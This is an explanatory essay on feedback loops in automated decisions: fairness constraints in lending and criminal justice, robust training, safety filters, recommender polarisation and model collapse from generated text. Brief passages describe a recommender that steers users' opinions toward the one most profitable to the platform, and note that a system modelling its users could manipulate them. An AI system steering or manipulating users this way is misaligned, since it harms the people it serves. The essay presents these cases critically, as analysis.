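A real institution's acceptance rates would change over time, because it lowers its threshold for a group when more of that group is qualified. Under a fairness constraint, each group's threshold also depends on how much of the other group is qualified. *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* analyses the full feedback loop for an institution with a myopic policy.

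An equilibrium exists if the four probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1 and the thresholds vary continuously with the qualification rates. The two rules then map the square of possible rate pairs continuously into itself, so Brouwer's theorem applies.

Uniqueness needs further conditions. At equilibrium, the ratio of unqualified to qualified people in a group satisfies

(1 − q)/q = (1 − g₁)/g₀.

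When acceptance weakens effort, the right-hand side, h, rises with the group's own q, because a higher rate leads to more acceptances and so to less effort. The left-hand side falls as q rises, so for any given rate in the other group the two sides can be equal at only one value of q. The equilibrium is then unique if h changes by less than one unit per unit change in the other group's rate. When acceptance helps, both sides fall as q rises and could be equal at more than one value, so the theorem also requires h to change by less than one unit per unit change in the group's own rate. These conditions hold if acceptance and rejection have similar enough effects on people, but they don't ensure that the system reaches the equilibrium.

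When the equilibrium is unique, the paper can compare the long-run gap with and without a constraint. It confirms the reversal in the frozen example for groups whose features follow the same distributions but whose members respond differently to decisions. Demographic parity and equal opportunity both narrow the gap or leave it unchanged when acceptance helps, and widen it or leave it unchanged when acceptance weakens effort. The disadvantaged group never overtakes the other in either case.

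Constraints can do more good when the groups differ in their features but respond to decisions in the same way. Suppose that qualified people have the same scores in both groups, that unqualified people tend to score lower in group B, and that acceptance helps people become qualified. An unconstrained policy then leaves group B with the lower qualification rate if the gain from accepting a qualified person is large enough compared with the loss from accepting an unqualified one, because fewer of group B's unqualified members are accepted. Equal opportunity always narrows this gap. Demographic parity either narrows it or reverses it, so that group A has the lower rate.

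The paper also reports equilibria computed for randomly chosen parameters. The examples below give the gap in percentage points, and a negative number means the other group ends up behind.

| What differs between the groups | Effect of acceptance | No constraint | Equal opportunity | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses to decisions | Weakens effort | 18.5 | 21.1 | 28.0 |
| Responses to decisions | Weakens effort | 38.6 | 41.5 | 43.4 |
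| Responses to decisions | Helps | 61.3 | 48.7 | 36.1 |
| Responses to decisions | Helps | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Scores of unqualified people | Helps | 26.4 | 17.4 | 0.2 |
| Scores of unqualified people | Helps | 2.1 | 1.8 | −0.06 |

Of the two constraints, parity has the larger effect in both directions. It reverses the gap in the last row, but the new gap is tiny. The effects vary a lot, and in the fourth row neither constraint makes much difference.

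Constraints can also create a gap in qualification rates between groups that would otherwise be equal. The paper shows that, for any set of score distributions, some response probabilities lead both groups to the same qualification rate under an unconstrained policy. Adding either constraint preserves this equality if the two groups have the same score distributions, but breaks it if the distributions differ, whether acceptance helps or weakens effort. It breaks because the constraint moves the thresholds away from the values that had balanced the groups' different circumstances. Such a balance requires a coincidence, so the paper describes unequal outcomes as the more common case when there is no constraint.

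### Simulations with credit scores and reoffending

The 2020 paper then simulated its dynamics using American credit scores from the same source that Liu and colleagues had used. At the start, 34% of the Black group and 76% of the white group could repay. The simulation assumed that being accepted for a loan improves people's ability to repay, because studies of group lending had found that training and leadership among borrowers can improve repayment.

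When both groups responded to decisions in the same way, demographic parity generally led them to nearly equal repayment rates across a wide range of response probabilities. Equal opportunity was less reliable. It worked well when rejected people who could repay usually stayed able to repay, but when they usually lost that ability, inequality grew as loans became more effective at helping unqualified borrowers. The gap was larger if the Black group also had lower chances of becoming or staying qualified.

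Demographic parity lowered Black applicants' average score in the 2018 simulation but brought the groups together in the 2020 one, mainly because the two make different assumptions about how a loan affects someone unlikely to repay. In the 2018 simulation, Liu and colleagues assumed that such a borrower would probably default and lose 150 points. In the 2020 simulation, acceptance makes everyone at least as likely to be qualified in the next round, so lending too freely can't lower a group's qualification rate. The credit records alone can't be used to determine which assumption is closer to the truth, because they don't show how the same people would have fared under a different lending policy.

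Another simulation used 5,278 records from COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to predict reoffending. In this data, a "qualified" person is someone who reoffends, and "accepting" them means jailing them. The case where acceptance weakens effort is therefore the case where jail makes people less likely to reoffend. The simulation had no fairness constraint. In each round, it adjusted the mix of records to match the current reoffending rate and applied the classifier again.

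In 29% of 125 settings of the response probabilities where jail made people less likely to reoffend, the reoffending rate kept oscillating. When many people reoffend, the classifier recommends jail for many, which lowers the rate. It then recommends jail for few, and the rate rises again. If each reaction is strong enough, the swings don't die out. The share of oscillating settings rose to 36% with a lower threshold for jailing people and fell to 12% with a higher one. No oscillation occurred in the settings where jail made people more likely to reoffend.

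The policy had no fairness constraints, so these oscillations are not evidence about the effect of such constraints. But the theorems on the long-run gap compare equilibria, so they don't cover a population that keeps oscillating and never reaches one. Two groups that rose and fell together could satisfy demographic parity throughout.

According to the 2020 paper, the response probabilities are extremely hard to measure, and small changes in them can sometimes reverse a conclusion. A reversal is most likely when acceptance affects qualified and unqualified people in opposite ways, for example by helping unqualified borrowers to qualify while making qualified ones complacent. An institution might then be unable to predict even whether a constraint will widen or narrow the gap.

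## Designing guarantees for the whole trajectory

An institution that can't predict how people will respond can still limit how badly it serves any group. The method with the weakest assumptions needs only a lower bound on each group's share of users. Other methods need a model of the response, the chance to experiment, or a bound on the worst people might do.

### Protecting groups that nobody has labelled

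Hashimoto and colleagues proposed distributionally robust training as a remedy for shrinking user groups. Each current user gets a weight w, and the weights average 1. Ordinary training sets every weight to 1. The chi-square divergence of a reweighted population from the original is the average of (w − 1)², and the chi-square ball contains every reweighting whose divergence is within a chosen radius. The service picks the classifier with the lowest worst-case loss over the reweightings in this ball.

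Focusing on a group with share n is one such reweighting, and it needs no weight above 1/n. If n_min is the smallest share that any group might have, a radius of

(1/n_min − 1)²

is large enough to include every group. The worst-case loss over the ball is then at least as high as each group's own loss, so a low worst-case loss protects all of them, even though the service doesn't know who belongs to which group.

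This radius is larger than necessary. For a group with a 10% share it is 81, but if the group's members have weight 10 and everyone else has weight 0, the average of (w − 1)² is only 0.1 × 81 + 0.9 × 1 = 9. A radius of 81 also covers groups as small as 1.2% of users, which makes training more cautious than a 10% floor requires.

In practice, the service picks a cutoff η instead of searching through reweightings. It then minimises the average of (loss − η)² over all users, counting those whose loss is below η as zero.

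Robust training can perform much worse on average when groups want opposite things. In the forecasting example from the section on participation, suppose that 90% of users have the outcome −1 and 10% have +1. Ordinary training forecasts −0.8, which gives the large group a loss of 0.04 and the small group a loss of 3.24, or 0.36 on average. Robust training forecasts 0, which gives everyone a loss of 1. If the retention rate is exp(−L), the small group's retention rises from 4% to 37%, and the large group's falls from 96% to 37%. With equal arrivals, the groups then move towards equal size, but the service becomes much smaller.

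### From one round to the next

A bound on today's loss becomes a guarantee for later rounds if it keeps enough members of each group in the system. Let r_k be group k's retention rate, r_max an upper limit on every group's retention rate, and f_k the group's share of new arrivals. Hashimoto and colleagues' condition for the group to stay above the floor n_min can be written as

(1 − r_k)/(1 − r_max) ≤ f_k/n_min.

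Suppose the floor is 10%, the group supplies 20% of arrivals, and no group keeps more than 90% of its users. The right-hand side is 2, so the group may lose at most 20% of its users per round, twice the rate at which the best-served users leave.

The proof then proceeds by induction over rounds. If the group's share is above the floor, the group is inside the ball, so the worst-case loss bounds the group's own loss. If that bound is low enough, enough members stay to satisfy the condition, and the share is above the floor again in the next round. The argument also requires that f_k exceed n_min and that the service start with no more users than its arrivals could sustain at a retention rate of r_max. It doesn't require a fair equilibrium to exist, because it shows only that the states above the floor form an invariant set.

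The weak point in this argument is the assumption that the worst-case loss will be low enough to keep people using the service. Robust training minimizes that loss, but the minimum may still be too high, and a service can't tell without knowing its retention curve. Hashimoto and colleagues concede that the condition is hard to verify in practice. Their simulations are more encouraging. In the two-group classification task, where ordinary training eventually failed the smaller group, a robustly trained classifier was still 75% accurate for that group when it made up only 1% of the data.

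They also compared the two kinds of training in their autocomplete survey, with 50 paid workers trying each system in each dialect. For African-American English, robust training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 on a five-point scale and retention from 0.7 to 0.85. If users behaved as these workers said they would, the group's size would level off at 6.7 times the number of users who join each round, instead of 3.3 times.

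Satisfaction and retention fell slightly for Standard American English, the majority group. Hashimoto and colleagues don't report the change in average accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show how much the service lost overall.

Robust training can also protect the wrong people, since it gives more weight to users with high losses, including those whose data is corrupted or malicious. Hashimoto and colleagues advise against using it for loans, criminal justice and admissions, because the high-loss users it finds may not match the groups that have suffered discrimination.

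### Choosing an equilibrium in advance

An institution that knows how acceptance and rejection change people can choose a policy based on the population that the policy eventually produces. *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* gives three results of this kind for cases with a unique equilibrium.

The first applies when the institution must satisfy a fairness constraint in every round. Many pairs of thresholds satisfy it, and the most profitable pair isn't always the best for the population. Consistently lower thresholds raise both groups' long-run qualification rates if acceptance helps people qualify, while higher thresholds raise them if acceptance weakens effort. In the earlier example where acceptance helps, accepting 70% of each group instead of 50% would raise group B's long-run rate from 50% to 57% and group A's from 70% to 77%. Parity holds throughout, but the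 gap in qualification rates stays at 20 points.

This reduces immediate profit, but the paper constructs a case in which slightly lower thresholds increase the institution's average long-run profit because more of its applicants become qualified.

Designers have to know how a decision affects later behavior before they can choose which way to move the threshold. In the paper's COMPAS simulation, "acceptance" meant jail. Among the cases that settled, lowering the threshold for jail always reduced long-run reoffending when jail discouraged it, and raising the threshold reduced reoffending 99% of the time when jail encouraged it. When jail affected past reoffenders and others in opposite ways, neither change was reliable.

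In the second result, the constraint is dropped and each group has its own threshold, chosen to equalize qualification rates. A fixed threshold is enough to reach any attainable rate. It keeps the chances of becoming qualified (g₀) and staying qualified (g₁) constant, so each round multiplies the distance from equilibrium by g₁ − g₀. Because this factor lies strictly between −1 and 1, the rate converges from any starting point.

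The attainable rates lie between the one that results from rejecting everyone and the one that results from accepting everyone:

T₀₀/(1 − T₁₀ + T₀₀) and T₀₁/(1 − T₁₁ + T₀₁).

As before, the indices stand for a person's current qualification and the institution's decision. The table uses the earlier response probabilities for the case where acceptance helps.

| Group | Long-run q if rejected | Long-run q if accepted |
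|---|---|---|
| A | 53% | 87% |
| B | 33% | 67% |
| B, with every probability 0.1 lower | 17% | 50% |

Groups A and B can both reach any rate from 53% to 67%. To bring both to 60%, an institution that accepts people regardless of qualification would accept 20% of group A and 80% of group B. With the lower probabilities, group B can't get above 50% and group A can't fall below 53%, so no threshold policy can make the groups equal.

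In that case the institution has to change the response itself. The third result shows that raising any of a group's four probabilities raises its long-run qualification rate. If training for newly accepted people increased their chance of becoming qualified from 0.3 to 0.4, the top of group B's range would rise from 50% to 57%, and equality would be possible again. Supporting rejected people also raises the rate, provided the policy rejects some people.

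Equal qualification rates would also ease the conflict between fairness conditions, because accepting exactly the qualified people would then satisfy both equal opportunity and demographic parity. Valdrighi and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Somerstep and colleagues that the effects of decisions can remove the incompatibility between common fairness measures.

### More than two states

People have credit scores as well as a qualified or unqualified status. Rateike, Valera and Forré (2023), in *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, extend equilibrium design to such cases. They model each group as a Markov chain, a process in which the chances for the next round depend only on the present state. The chance of moving from score x to score k is

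Σ P(k | x, decision, outcome) × P(decision | x) × P(outcome | x),

where the sum runs over acceptance and rejection and over repayment and default. The bank controls only the middle term.

A standard theorem guarantees that the distribution of scores converges to the same limit from any starting point if people can move from any score to any other, possibly over several rounds, and don't return to scores in a fixed cycle. A positive chance of keeping one's current score rules out such a cycle. Rateike and colleagues add both conditions to an optimisation problem. A bank might maximise long-run profit subject to equal long-run score distributions across groups, while a non-profit lender might require only enough profit to continue.

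The first condition excludes many ordinary lending rules. If rejected applicants keep their scores, as in Liu and colleagues' model, everyone below a strict cutoff stays there, and the final distribution depends on where people started. The condition would hold only if the bank accepted some applicants at every score or people had another way to raise their scores.

If the optimiser finds a suitable policy, convergence follows. But such a policy may not exist, and one that does may still treat people badly along the way. The bank also needs to estimate people's response accurately, and that response must stay the same over time. Suppose that in the two-group example unqualified members of group B become qualified after acceptance with probability 0.3, but the institution believes the probability is 0.4. Accepting 80% of the group would then bring its rate to 54%, not the intended 60%.

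### Correcting the gap as it changes

Feedback can correct such errors without a full model. Raab and Liu designed a controller for their population of people who copy successful members of their own group. It starts from the bank's common threshold and moves each group's threshold according to the group's present qualification rate. Their formula for any number of groups simplifies to a shift of

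−κ(q − q̄)/(q(1 − q)),

where q̄ is the overall qualification rate and κ sets the strength of the correction.

The controller lowers the threshold for the more qualified group and raises it for the less qualified one. In Raab and Liu's model, easy loans lead people to copy unqualified borrowers, so a higher threshold makes qualification the more successful choice.

Near equilibrium, shifting the threshold changes a group's qualification rate in proportion to q(1 − q). The formula's denominator cancels this factor, so every group's distance from q̄ shrinks by the same fraction each round. To a first approximation, the overall rate therefore stays constant while the gap closes.

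With the payoffs in Raab and Liu's simulation and κ = 0.1, the gap shrinks by about 12% per round and halves in about five rounds. If 63% of one group and 22% of the other are qualified, the controller would initially accept 85% of qualified people in the first group and 80% in the second. This violates equal opportunity, but the violation shrinks as the gap does. In their simulation, demographic parity instead eased access for the less qualified group, which ended up with many loans and few qualified members.

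Once the gap is gone, the bank can switch the controller off, because the population has moved to another point on the line of equilibria and stays there. A small shift in everyone's threshold has no lasting effect, because the population returns when the shift ends. Raab and Liu note that the bank can combine the controller with such a shift so that it never rejects anyone the common threshold would have accepted.

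The controller needs the groups' sizes and current qualification rates, as well as whether raising a threshold increases or decreases qualification. In this model, raising a threshold increases qualification at the stable line of equilibria, but if acceptance helped people qualify, the same controller would widen the gap. The proof covers only very small shifts near equilibrium, though a simulation with two equally large groups suggests that the method also works farther from equilibrium.

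### Learning the response from live decisions

An institution that doesn't know the sign can try to learn it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, observes what follows, and favours the actions with better long-run results. Valdrighi and colleagues (2026), citing Yin and colleagues (2023) among others, describe this approach as suitable when the decision-maker knows how people respond or can explore at random while learning.

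*What Hides behind Unfairness?* (2024) proposes a method that learns several models of the response, so that disagreement between them indicates uncertainty. The method simulates possible plans a fixed number of steps ahead and ranks them by expected return, with a penalty for the estimated gap in well-being between groups. It also estimates how much of the gap comes from the environment by comparing expected rewards for members of different groups in the same state who receive the same decision. For example, if two borrowers with the same score receive the same loan but one gains less from it because of their group, the lender can't remove that difference by changing its acceptance rule.

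Under a penalty, a plan with a large gap can still be chosen if its return is large enough. Other methods limit the total violation of a fairness condition over T rounds. If the total grows no faster than √T, the average violation per round tends towards zero. But cutting the bound on that average to a tenth takes a hundred times as many rounds, and a lender that retrains quarterly needs 25 years for 100 rounds. People who apply early bear much of the violation, and fairer decisions in later rounds don't compensate them.

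Exploration also harms people. To learn how a loan affects someone with a 50% chance of repaying, a bank has to make such loans. With Liu and colleagues' score changes, each would lower the borrower's credit score by 37.5 points on average. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, finds that reinforcement learning needs too much data for many real settings. Rateike and colleagues similarly object that it has succeeded mostly where a game or simulator was available.

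The survey also recommends more research on the tension between fairness at every step and fairness at the end. The 2026 work on the price of fairness in long-term selection requires fairness only at the end, so an institution can treat groups unequally along the way.

### Testing delayed outcomes before adopting a policy

A bank can reduce the risk by trying a policy on a sample and waiting for the result. Suppose it wants to be 95% confident that a new lending rule won't lower group B's average score. It applies the rule to m randomly chosen members of the group and waits until every borrower has repaid or defaulted. Each person's score changes by something between −150 and +75 points. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, the true average change is at least the measured one minus

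225√(ln 20/(2m)),

with 95% confidence. For 1,000 people the margin is 8.7 points, so a measured gain of 10.5 points passes the test. For 500 people it is 12.3 points, and the same gain fails.

If a bank adopts only policies that pass the test, it has a guarantee about a delayed outcome, but not about the whole trajectory. A policy that does harm only after a second loan would pass, and so might one whose effects reverse once enough people have changed their behaviour. The people in the sample are also exposed to the policy before anyone knows it is safe. Testing many policies at the same confidence level makes it likely that a harmful one will eventually pass by chance.

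Past records can replace the trial only if the bank has sometimes made the decisions that the new rule would make.

### Staying inside a safe set

Control engineers often require a system to remain safe under every disturbance they consider possible. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, apply this approach to the loop between AI systems and their users. They define safety as continuing to meet people's critical needs. They treat these needs as hard constraints, but treat values as objectives to satisfy as well as possible.

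One of their examples is a car approaching stopped traffic at high speed. Accelerating causes no collision now, but it may make one unavoidable a few seconds later. The car is safe only if some course of action would avoid a collision whatever other people do within the assumed limits. The largest safe set contains every state from which such a course of action exists. It is an invariant set for a system that can choose its own actions but not people's responses.

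To compute it, let ℓ(x) be the margin by which state x avoids failure, with negative values meaning failure. The safety value V(x) is the smallest margin the system will ever have if it acts as well as possible and people respond as badly as the model allows. Apart from random observations, it satisfies

V(x) = max over actions, min over responses, of min{ℓ(x), V(next state)}.

The largest safe set consists of the states with V(x) ≥ 0.

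A single qualification rate is enough to show the calculation. Add two terms to the curve from the first section:

q(t+1) = 3q(t)² − 2q(t)³ + u + w.

Here u is support, which the institution can set anywhere from 0 to 0.05, and w is an unpredictable part of the response, which can range from −0.02 to 0.02. Rates can't exceed 1, and the institution must keep q at or above 0.3.

The calculation starts with all the rates that meet the floor today and removes those from which q could fall below 0.3 in the next round despite full support. In the worst case, support and disturbance together add 0.03, so this step removes every rate below 0.341. The next round must then end at 0.341 or above, which removes rates below 0.371. Further repetitions raise the boundary to 0.393, then 0.407, and eventually 0.439. Rates from 0.439 to 1 form the largest safe set. A group that starts at 0.40 would meet the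 floor for three more rounds in the worst case and fall to 0.27 in the fourth.

The institution doesn't have to provide full support all the time. Bajcsy and Fisac propose a safety filter, which lets a system follow its usual policy and switches to a fallback policy only when the next action could lead out of the safe set. Suppose the usual policy is to give no support. At q = 0.50, the worst next rate is 0.48, so the filter allows it. At q = 0.45, the worst next rate is 0.405. This would pass a one-step check against the floor of 0.3, but it lies outside the safe set, so the filter intervenes. Support of 0.034 is enough to keep the rate inside.

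### Why models of people make this difficult

The safe set depends heavily on how unpredictable people are.

| Maximum support | Unpredictable part of the response | Safe starting rates |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | 50% and above |
| none | ±2 points | 54% and above |
| 5 points | ±2 points | 44% and above |
| 5 points | ±5 points | 50% and above |
| 5 points | ±10 points | 60% and above |
| 5 points | ±15 points | none |

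The guarantee fails if people act outside the assumed bound on their behaviour. Widening the bound makes this less likely but shrinks the safe set, possibly to nothing. Bajcsy and Fisac report the same problem with automated vehicles, where rigidly pessimistic assumptions about other road users make the vehicles overcautious even in ordinary traffic. They hope that generative models trained on large amounts of human behaviour can supply bounds that fit the context, but call this an open problem.

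People's beliefs and intentions are also hidden, so the system has to estimate them. If its estimate of the present state is wrong, a filter that relies on that estimate can fail to prevent harm. The system may also miss the failure, because psychological harm from a chatbot's remark can be harder to detect than a collision, which sensors can register.

Larger systems are also harder to check. The example has one number, which a computer can check at 100 values in an instant. A population described by ten numbers has 100¹⁰ combinations at the same resolution. Learning methods can approximate the safety value for large systems, but the guarantee is then statistical rather than a proof. Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge that even a high-confidence guarantee allows rare disasters.

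### Consent and legitimacy

An institution that picks an equilibrium decides what a population should become, and none of these methods requires it to consult that population. The plan may also harm some people to benefit others. In the two-group example, equality at 60% requires rejecting four fifths of group A, including most of its qualified members. People rejected to improve a future statistic have grounds for complaint even if the plan works.

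One reply is that institutions steer populations anyway. Raab and Liu describe fairness interventions as control policies that select a system's future, whether or not anyone intends it. A bank that retrains only for profit also moves people towards an outcome it hasn't examined. This is a good argument against treating the myopic policy as neutral, but it doesn't give the bank authority to choose the outcome. People can at least dispute a target if it is explicit. Rateike and colleagues add that a fixed policy makes decisions consistent and predictable, which may increase trust.

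Hashimoto and colleagues appeal to the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that an arrangement can last if it does the most for the worst-off group, because minorities consent to it. But this consent to a principle is inferred by argument, and users never actually give it. Critics of Rawls also object that judging a whole arrangement by its worst-off group is too cautious. Users who dislike an autocomplete system can at least leave, but someone who needs a loan may have nowhere else to go.

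A system with a detailed model of how people respond over the long run could use it to manipulate its users for someone else's benefit. Bajcsy and Fisac raise this risk and reply that a safety filter needs only the range of plausible responses, not the likelihood of each. This makes its predictions harder to exploit. Their reply is weaker for methods that aim at a chosen equilibrium, because these methods depend on estimating the likelihoods.

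A floor is easier to justify than a target, because it rules out a few bad outcomes and leaves the rest to the people affected. Someone still has to set the floor. Bajcsy and Fisac would have society's representatives set universal rules and let individuals add their own needs, with standards and regulators to oversee the result. The law may also prohibit some methods. *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* notes that group-specific policies might be prohibited in settings such as criminal justice, and that even short-term violations of fairness can lead to costly lawsuits.

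## Loops through recommendations and generated text

A lender's classifier can change whether people repay, what their records show and whether they apply. A video platform can change what people want to watch, and a language model can change the text that later models learn from. Recommendations and generated text therefore both affect the data that later training uses as ground truth.

### A recommender that moves opinions

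De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, follow each user's opinion x on a single topic, from 0 (strong disinterest) to 1 (strong interest). In each round the platform shows content with a stance s, also between 0 and 1, and the opinion moves part of the way towards it:

x(t+1) = (1 − α)x(t) + αs(t).

The parameter α, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the content influences users. The population state d is the distribution of x across users. If the platform always showed everyone the same s, each round would multiply every user's distance from s by 1 − α, and all opinions would converge to s.

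The platform in the paper instead shows content with stance 1 to users above 0.5 and stance 0 to everyone else, on the assumption that people engage with content they agree with. Both 0 and 1 are then stable equilibria, and 0.5 divides their basins of attraction. With α = 0.1, users who start at 0.49 and 0.51 reach 0.17 and 0.83 after ten rounds.

Under a smoother rule, users move apart when the platform exaggerates their leanings. Suppose, for illustration, that the platform shows a user with leaning x content at s = 0.5 + g(x − 0.5), cut off at 0 and 1, where g measures how much it exaggerates that leaning. Until the cutoff applies, each round multiplies the distance between x and 0.5 by 1 + α(g − 1), so the distance grows when g > 1.

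| What the platform shows | Long-run opinions |
|---|---|
| A milder version of the user's opinion (g below 1) | everyone converges to 0.5 |
| Exactly the user's opinion (g = 1) | nobody moves |
| A stronger version (g above 1) | users above 0.5 go to 1, users below go to 0 |
| Stance 0 or 1 by the threshold rule, with some random content | opinions keep moving, mostly near the two ends |

The multiplier has the same form as the one for damped retraining when people move with the prediction. A small α therefore delays polarisation but doesn't prevent it.

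The last row shows the first remedy that De Pasquale and colleagues examine. If the platform replaces a fifth of its recommendations with content of random stance, users above 0.5 see an average stance of 0.9, and their opinions fluctuate around that value. The opinions of users below 0.5 fluctuate around 0.1. The gap between the camps narrows from 1 to 0.8, but both remain, because a user crosses the middle only after an unlikely run of opposing content.

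In a simulation with 100 users and 30 rounds, De Pasquale and colleagues found that more random content lowered both polarisation and engagement. Engagement fell because they assumed that users engage only with content they agree with, though they note that people also respond to content that offends or enrages them. They suggest choosing items that introduce a new viewpoint but suit the user in other ways, which should reduce engagement less than random choice does. Even this may have little effect if users mostly talk to like-minded friends.

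According to *Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025), an earlier theoretical study by Jiang and colleagues similarly found that a perfectly accurate recommender quickly narrows users' interests. The study also found that randomness in users' choices and a larger pool of items slow this narrowing.

### What planning ahead changes

In this model, a recommender that plans ahead for engagement alone would polarise users just as a short-sighted one does. Let engagement be xs + (1 − x)(1 − s), which is high when content and opinion agree. The threshold rule maximises engagement in the current round. It also moves each user as far as possible towards the nearer extreme, where later engagement is highest, so planning ahead leads to the same rule.

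The two recommenders differ when one opinion is worth more to the platform. Suppose engagement with stance 1 counts double, so the total is 2xs + (1 − x)(1 − s). A myopic recommender then shows stance 1 only to users with x above 1/3. The table follows a user who starts at x = 0.3, with α = 0.1.

| Round | Opinion, myopic | Engagement, myopic | Opinion, planner | Engagement, planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
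| 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 1.46 |
| Long run | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The planner gives up a little engagement in the first round but has a higher total by the third. If it is patient enough, it moves every user to 1. This ends polarisation by eliminating one of the opinions, an outcome few people would consider a success. Moving users in this way is an example of what Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering.

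De Pasquale and colleagues favour planning with a different objective, a discounted sum of future rewards that include fairness as well as engagement. The state is the fraction of active users in each of two groups. A myopic platform favours the more active group, so the other group sees less content that suits it and becomes even less active. A planner may give the second group more exposure for a while, at some loss of immediate reward, and reach a state where both groups stay active. They make this comparison in words and don't solve the problem for a particular population. Because the planner's objective also includes fairness, planning alone may not account for the better outcome.

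### Keeping creators on the platform

The paper's worked example of a fairness intervention concerns content creators. Two user groups have 100 members each, and a third has 10. Each user receives one recommendation, and the entries below give the value of each creator's content to each group.

| | Creator 1 | Creator 2 | Creator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (100 users) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Group 2 (100 users) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
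| Group 3 (10 users) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

A platform that maximises immediate value shows Creator 1 to the large groups and Creator 2 to the small one, group 3, so every user gets a value of 0.9. But Creator 2 reaches only 4.8% of users. In the model, creators tend to leave if they reach less than about 10% of users, so Creator 2 almost certainly leaves, and the best content left for group 3 is worth 0.2.

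The platform can prevent this by guaranteeing every creator a minimum share of recommendations. With these numbers, a 15% guarantee would keep Creator 2 but reduce immediate value by 21%, mostly because the platform would also have to promote Creator 3, whom hardly anyone wants. The platform could instead make each creator's minimum proportional to their total value to all users. If that minimum were high enough to give Creator 2 the same 15%, immediate value would fall by only 6%, and Creator 3 would leave.

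Which guarantee works better depends on how creators and users respond, and De Pasquale and colleagues don't conclude that the second is always better. Creator 3, for example, might offer a viewpoint that users would otherwise never see, or might improve with an audience.

The platform can meet an exposure guarantee over a week or a month rather than in every ranking. One method tracks each creator's exposure so far and raises the scores of those who are behind schedule in proportion to their shortfall. A news site could then show more sport at the weekend, when sports readers visit, and less on other days. This sacrifices less relevance than a fixed quota in every ranking, but a creator who leaves in the first week does not benefit if the platform only meets the target in the fourth.

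### When quality survives the feedback

Strong feedback need not hide which content is better. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt shows this with the watch-time example from the first section, now for many videos at once. Let θ be the list of predicted watch times, u the list of the videos' own appeal, k the strength of that appeal and b the strength of the feedback from promotion. Retraining gives

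θ(t+1) = ku + bθ(t),

which runs away when b exceeds 1. Hardt's remedy is to rescale the predictions after every retraining so that their squares add up to 1. This preserves their ranking and discards their overall size. His main theorem for this method covers any k above 0 and any b from 0 upwards, however large. If φ is the angle between the predictions and u, then each round multiplies tan(φ/2) by at most b/(k + b). The predictions therefore converge to the direction of u, unless they start exactly opposite to it.

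Take two videos with appeal 0.8 and 0.6, and let k = 1 and b = 3. The platform starts with the wrong order.

| Round | Predictions without rescaling | Predictions with rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.60 and 0.80 |
| 1 | 2.6 and 3.0 | 0.65 and 0.76 |
| 2 | 8.6 and 9.6 | 0.69 and 0.72 |
| 3 | 26.6 and 29.4 | 0.72 and 0.69 |

The worse video stays ahead forever without rescaling, but with it the better one leads from round 3, and the predictions approach 0.8 and 0.6. A penalty of weight δ on large predictions also works if b is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ.

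Convergence can still be slow. If 90% of a click reflects the platform's ranking and 10% the item's quality, the factor is 0.9. If the angle starts at 90 degrees, the theorem then guarantees an angle below 10 degrees only after 24 rounds. But the platform can find u without waiting for convergence if k, b and the videos' appeal stay constant. Each change in the unrescaled predictions is then b times the previous one, so the platform can calculate b from two successive updates and get u by subtraction.

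The theorem requires an appeal u that the platform doesn't influence. The opinion model has no such appeal, because a user who keeps seeing stance 1 ends up with opinion 1 regardless of their starting opinion. Retraining would then fit a preference that the platform helped create.

### How rare text disappears

The same approach applies to language models that learn partly from earlier models' output. Suppose a phrase appears in a fraction p of a model's texts, and the next model learns from N of those texts and reproduces their frequencies exactly:

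chance that the phrase is missing from the N texts = (1 − p)ᴺ

share of the phrase after a round in which it is missing = 0, permanently.

A phrase with an initial share of p = 0.001 has a 37% chance of vanishing in the first round and about an 84% chance of vanishing within ten rounds, if the sample size per round is N = 1,000. Its average share over many repetitions stays at 0.001 because the phrase spreads in the few runs where it survives. In the long run, it vanishes with probability 99.9% and otherwise takes over completely.

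A frequency of zero is an absorbing state, an equilibrium that the system can enter but not leave. According to *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026), early work on retraining showed that discrete systems drift towards such states and lose the tails of their distributions. This loss is part of model collapse. But a real language model can produce a phrase that is missing from its latest training data, so the loss need not be permanent.

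Adding fresh human text allows a phrase that has disappeared from the training set to return. If 100 of the 1,000 texts come from people who still use the phrase at the original rate, a lost phrase has about a 10% chance of returning in each round. In the long run, it is still missing from about two thirds of training sets, compared with 37% if people wrote all the texts. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse* therefore forecasts how likely a model's coverage of rare content is to fall below a chosen level within a limited number of rounds, and allows for later recovery.

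### How much human text is enough

With unlimited data, the sampling loss disappears and the arithmetic becomes simpler. Let P\* be the distribution of human text, P(t) the model's distribution and c the share of fresh human text in each training set. Hardt assumes that the model fits its data perfectly, so

P(t+1) = cP\* + (1 − c)P(t).

Each round of training multiplies the model's distance from human text by 1 − c, where c is the share of human text in the training data. With 10% human text, 35% of the original distance is left after ten rounds. With none, the model never changes, so in this idealised setting training only on generated text does no further damage.

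The share of human text can also shrink over time. As long as no training set is entirely human, Hardt proves that the model converges to P\* exactly when the shares add up to infinity. For example, shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on leave a fraction 1/(T + 1) of the original distance to P\* after T rounds. Shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on have a finite sum, and the distance shrinks toward half its original value instead of zero.

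Many developers keep their old data and add to it. The pool then contains the errors of every earlier model, and the distance shrinks like t⁻ᶜ instead of (1 − c)ᵗ, where c is now the human share of each addition. At c = 0.1, halving the distance takes about 1,000 times as many rounds as have already passed. Hardt proves these results for exact training on whole populations and doesn't test them on language models.

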